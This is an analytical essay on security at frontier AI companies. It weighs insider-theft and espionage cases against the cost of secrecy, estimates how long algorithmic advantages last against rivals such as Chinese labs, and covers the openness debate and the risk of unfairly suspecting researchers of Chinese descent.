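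OpenAI trains its staff in counter-intelligence. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes briefings that include examples of old Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats through sex. Leading laboratories tell employees to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners cannot read them. Anthropic requires more than one employee to authorise access to its core datasets. Since 2018, Google has used an AI system called Facade to look for suspicious activity in its access logs. Facade did not prevent Linwei Ding's thefts, which went undetected at first because he pasted the material into Apple's Notes and converted the notes to PDFs.

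A recent arrest shows why companies are taking these steps and how much they had left to do. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Nobody has shown that he obtained technical secrets. A court filing says he also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, so there is now a real case behind the worry that such tools help insiders search a company's files.

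Former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the discovery of the recorder. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who said staff had been raising concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

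OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that its shared repository doesn't contain model weights or the critical details of its models. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. In August 2026, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security systems.

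No leading company has published an audited security level, so outsiders must rely on estimates. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some well behind. She was discussing weights and data centres, and considered algorithmic secrets even harder to protect. Her estimate is now 18 months old, and the companies have tightened their controls since. But if Reuters' sources are right about the shared repository, OpenAI until recently fell short of need-to-know sharing, which RAND places at ISL2, for part of its work.

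Companies aim for stronger security than they are known to have achieved. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4 as the standard. The recommendation does not show that Anthropic has reached SL4.

### The cost to research

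The main objection is that tight controls slow research down. Researchers wait for permission to run experiments, cannot use some of their usual tools and have fewer colleagues they can discuss a problem with. They may also repeat work that another team has done in secret. Thiergart, who wants companies to be able to reach SL5, accepts much of this objection. She said in her talk that the extreme compartmentalization usual in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances take too long.

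Safety research may suffer more than other work. Much of it is testing the newest model in many ways to find out how it misbehaves, which requires giving many people access to what the company most wants to protect. Under the draft SL5 standard, researchers who study a model's internal workings would have to do so inside the weight enclaves, where they could run only code that the company had tested and signed, so they could not try a new idea the same day.

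Confidentiality rules can also conflict with outside scrutiny. In autumn 2026 OpenAI parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). All three worked on safety, and Abdullahi's *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (2026) connects the dismissals to questions about oversight and independent testing. The company may have been right to enforce its rules, but other safety researchers may now be more cautious about what they discuss with outsiders.

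Aschenbrenner replies that competition makes each company spend too little on security, because the whole country shares the benefit of keeping secrets from China. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, similarly wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Aschenbrenner argues that America would do better with 90% of its current research speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and every advance stolen immediately. He adds that introducing security measures gradually would hurt less than a sudden crackdown later, and that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would leave time for safety work.

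The comparison depends on figures Aschenbrenner chose for illustration. Controls increase a country's lead only if they slow its own laboratories by less than stolen insights would have sped up its rivals. A 10% slowdown easily meets that condition if the alternative is losing every secret immediately, but less easily if only some secrets leak and rivals need months to use them. The 10% figure is also for fairly modest measures, and he gives none for the guarded sites and security-cleared staff that he thinks companies will eventually need.

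Companies sometimes accept delay voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. The delay is a real sacrifice by one company, but the security work concerns weights, and protecting insights would restrict far more of its researchers' daily work.

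RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest controls were worth their cost, but even those who stressed the cost generally did not dispute the need for strong security. Whether such controls are worthwhile therefore depends on the value of the insights they protect, and partly on how long those insights stay valuable if a company keeps them secret.

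## The case that secrecy buys little time and costs too much

A secret insight gives its owner an advantage only until rivals steal it or discover it themselves. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of g each year, and secrecy keeps a company t years ahead, a rival needs gᵗ times as much computing power to match it.

### What a lead is worth

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner assumed that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. He also thought that America's secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. At his rate, a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires four. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so his figures are consistent. But at threefold a year, a three-month lead is worth only a factor of 3^0.25, or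 about 1.3, which a rival could match by using a third more chips.

The threefold rate describes language models up to 2023, and later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained to one recipe in several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra computing power adds on its own. They credited the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms, which came to about sixfold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no gain to fiftyfold, because results differed widely among the three families.

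The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published a higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper tracks the least computing power anyone has needed to match an existing level of capability, and finds that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold each year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, produced most of the effect. The commenter argued that their developers had used vast computing power to make up for poor algorithms, so the next models to match them looked remarkably efficient.

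| Yearly gain from algorithms | Value of a three-month lead | Value of a one-year lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (trend to 2023) | 1.3 times | 3 times | 25 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 times | 6 times | 15 months |
| 16 times (MIRI, low) | 2 times | 16 times | 10 months |
| 60 times (MIRI, high) | 2.8 times | 60 times | 7 months |

Even at the lowest rate, a one-year lead is worth having. Aschenbrenner guessed that American export controls make computing power perhaps three times more expensive for China, and a year of secrecy would have about the same effect.

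The formula assumes that an insight helps a thief as much as its owner, which is often untrue. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, one design improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times larger. The gap in computing power between Chinese laboratories and the leaders is far smaller than that, so the Chinese laboratories would lose only part of the benefit.

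A month of secrecy is probably also worth more now than when Aschenbrenner wrote. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's records of its models' error in predicting unseen text, measured before their later training. They found that this error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computing power also reduces the error, so the sevenfold figure is not a value for g, but it is hard to explain if algorithms are still improving at their old pace.

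### How quickly rivals catch up

Rivals can learn that something is possible without spying, and they often then work out how to do it themselves. The research group Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners managed after one had shown it was possible.

Its clearest example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind revealed in late 2020 that the system was far better than earlier methods, but did not publish the full design until July 2021. By then a small academic team had built its own system, RoseTTAFold, which it published the same day. The academics had known the broad outline of AlphaFold 2 but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. In seven months they reached about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2.

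Language models show the same pattern. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, a type of model that works through a problem at length before answering. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, and some used several times less computing power to train theirs. An Epoch AI author also reported hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks.

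Epoch AI doubts that copying lets a laboratory overcome a tenfold shortage of computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese developers face. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as China's MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could get the results from their competitors. The richest companies also learn from others' work by reading academic papers and studying open models.

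That argument weakens the case for secrecy, because it implies that a company can keep its lead after an idea leaks. But it concerns rivals that piece together a method from hints. A spy who stole the complete method, along with the records of what had failed, would save his employer many of the experiments that MiniMax and Zhipu now pay for.

Buck, an AI safety researcher with many friends at the leading AI companies, guesses in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that a job at one of them would be about as informative as seeing 2.5 months into the future of public news and rumour. The guess covers information useful for making AI safe, so it doesn't measure a commercial lead. Buck also doubts that the companies have much secret know-how, and reports that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it. A commenter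 disagreed, under the impression that companies had kept many trade secrets from the public and that far more leaks between companies than to developers of open models.

The commenter could not reconcile those secrets with how closely open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow the best closed ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that open models, many of them Chinese, had stayed a roughly constant time behind the frontier, even though the gap in training compute had grown. But Epoch AI also quotes Tang Jie, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

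A steady lag in test scores does not prove that Chinese developers know what American ones know. Distillation gives them some of a model's abilities without the method behind it, and the comparison leaves out unreleased American models. Still, if American secrets were worth a tenfold increase in computing power, on top of the tenfold advantage in hardware, it would be surprising for Chinese models to stay anywhere near the leaders.

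### Measuring the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much companies' private know-how contributes. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and fitted this equation:

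ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score and c is its training compute. δ is the effect of the release period, which reflects progress that all companies share. ν is the effect of the company, which should include any advantage from secret methods, and ε is the residual.

Which company built a model explains about 14% of the variation in scores across all the models, and up to 34% in narrower groups. Compared with minor developers, Microsoft, whose models in the sample are mostly small, used computing power about 60 times more efficiently, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times more efficiently. Shared progress made all developers about 7.5 times more efficient over the period.

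Among the best models, however, computing power matters far more than these differences. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to computing power. The amount used for the top model grew about 5,000-fold between the first and last parts of their sample, so even large gains in efficiency are modest by comparison. Private know-how mattered more for making small models perform well. Among the main developers, the computing power needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and private techniques contributed about as much to such gains as shared ones.

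These results count against the view that secrets decide who leads, but the equation can detect only some kinds of secret. It gives each company one fixed level of efficiency for all two and a half years. If a company found something in 2023 and its rivals copied it in 2024, much of the benefit would end up in the shared term or the remainder. The company term also includes good data, skilled engineering and training on the outputs of stronger models, none of which has to be secret. Mertens and colleagues have shown that lasting private advantages did little to determine the frontier up to early 2025, but a secret that lasted six months could have mattered a good deal without showing up in their estimate.

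### Reasoning models and the 2024 forecast

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that key breakthroughs for AGI would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected them to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and from related methods. The next big advance, reasoning models, did come from reinforcement learning, and a Chinese company had a working method seven months after he wrote.

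DeepSeek published that method in January 2025, with the weights of its R1 model. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. A program checks which are correct, and training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The central calculation is short:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

The insight is certainly simple enough to pass on in conversation at a party, but DeepSeek had already published the calculation in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. That was four months before Aschenbrenner's forecast and seven months before OpenAI released o1. OpenAI then gave a large hint itself when it announced that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that the results improved with more training and more time to think.

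Dated code and experiments from before the supposed leak would point to independent discovery, as would failed attempts that a thief would have known to avoid. Evidence of copying would include a source, a break-in, or shared details that serve no purpose, such as the same odd setting or the same mistake. In R1's case, the public evidence favours independent discovery. DeepSeek had been working on the problem for a year and described two approaches that had failed, and nobody has produced a stolen document or named a source. This does not rule out a tip that simple reinforcement learning was enough, which might have saved months and left no trace in the paper.

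The forecast is therefore right about where the knowledge would be, but its account of how the knowledge would get there is unproven. The forecast is also hard to test by looking at who leads. Aschenbrenner wrote that a few American laboratories would pull far ahead of open models unless their secrets leaked at once. They have not pulled far ahead, which he could attribute to leaks and his critics to talented researchers elsewhere.

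OpenAI's own secrecy seems to have worked for a while. Buck notes that an early version of o1, known as Q*, existed by November 2023, so OpenAI kept the model's abilities from the public for ten months. At a rate of three to six times a year, ten months of progress amounts to a factor of 2.5 to 4.5. R1 followed only four months after o1 went on sale. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew the technique. If so, OpenAI didn't realise it had a valuable secret, and it lost much of its lead by releasing a product.

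### Why secrets may still matter

Anthropic gives algorithms more credit than Mertens and colleagues' figures might suggest. According to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for a large part of AI's recent gains. He added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the industry's strongest, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the number. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, described reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as the stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Liberty Times reports that he credited its large-scale use with clear gains in ability, but that Anthropic has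 not disclosed which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed.

McCandlish's remark about outside guesses matters for the secret-sauce study, which needs training-compute figures that closed companies seldom publish. If outside estimates for earlier models were also too high, Mertens and colleagues credited hardware with some gains that came from know-how. Their data also end before Anthropic released any of the 2026 models McCandlish describes. But he still considers compute important for AI research, and his remarks concern how much algorithms help, not how long they stay secret, so they support a higher g but don't bear on t.

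t could grow for two reasons. First, average rates don't capture the rare breakthrough without which more computing power achieves little, and Aschenbrenner was most worried about such a breakthrough leaking. Second, companies may stop releasing their best models. Buck expects that a company that feels safely ahead and whose AI is speeding up its research will have less reason to sell its newest system. Rivals would then have neither a hint that something works nor a product to study.

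Secrets can still matter even though hardware is important. Aschenbrenner thinks China may eventually build data centres faster than America, because it can add electricity more easily. If computing power decides the race and China has more of it, America's main remaining advantage would be its algorithms. Epoch AI thinks export controls and weak domestic chip production will probably keep China from narrowing the gap in computing power much within two or three years, but it is much less sure about what happens after that.

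The harm secrecy does to America also depends on whether its rivals copy its research or make their own discoveries. Controls that slow research by 10% lose about five weeks of progress a year. If Chinese laboratories depend on American insights, the controls slow them too, and a longer delay before each leak is worth the lost progress. If they make their own discoveries, America loses another five weeks every year and gets little in return.

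### The defence of openness

Defenders of openness believe that AI improves faster and becomes safer when more people can examine it. In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg argued that wide scrutiny would make Meta's models safer and that outside developers would improve them. By April 2026, however, Meta reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next model private, at least at first.

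Secrecy has already limited outside scrutiny. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can see METR's conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning. Buck complains of a similar problem with character training, which shapes how a model behaves. Outsiders know little about how the leading companies do it, although it may matter a great deal for safety.

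A defender of secrecy can answer that METR did see the evidence. It was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to say where the removals mattered, so a company can submit to inspection without revealing its secrets to competitors. Companies could also publish their safety methods and keep secret the methods that make models more capable, where the two can be separated. The faster-progress argument is weaker in a contest between states, because a published insight speeds up China too. But a few chosen inspectors cannot replace a field of researchers trying to prove one another wrong.

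America had a similar argument during the Cold War, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American science. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academies, led by the physicist Dale Corson, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was getting a lot of American technology, but found that very little of the damage came from open scientific communication. It thought America would be safer trying to stay ahead through scientific achievement than trying to keep its science secret, and it recommended leaving most university research unrestricted.

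The panel did allow limited controls in a narrow grey area, where a technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing quickly, with little time between basic science and use.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- America is the only source, or any friendly countries that also have it protect it equally well.

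A defender of secrecy could accept this test and apply it to AI. A training recipe known only to one American company arguably meets every condition, and it is closer to the industrial know-how that worried the panel than to a university physics paper. But it no longer meets the fourth condition once someone else discovers it independently. After DeepSeek published its own way to train a reasoning model, restricting American papers on the same technique would have kept nothing from China.

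### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

Efforts to protect secrets can also harm people who come under suspicion. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a June 2026 hearing on economic espionage held by the House Select Committee on China. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the committee that China combines hacking, human spying, academic collaboration and investment to steal technology. Other witnesses and some lawmakers agreed that America must curb the theft, but warned that broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would make the country less secure. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for narrowly targeted measures.

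Critics of secrecy could point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. Under it, prosecutors charged several academics over their links to China, then dropped or lost a number of the cases. They abandoned the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, a year after his arrest.

America risks driving away people it needs. According to Epoch AI, the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Those who leave take their experience with them. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme.

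The Chinese government can pressure people through relatives in China, and Shedd's side has a serious point that a company shouldn't ignore a method its opponent uses. That is a reason to ask everyone with access to the most valuable secrets about foreign ties and pressures, and to limit how many people have that access, but it is a poor reason to judge people by ancestry. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes, American citizens with no family ties to China, spied for Moscow and Havana.
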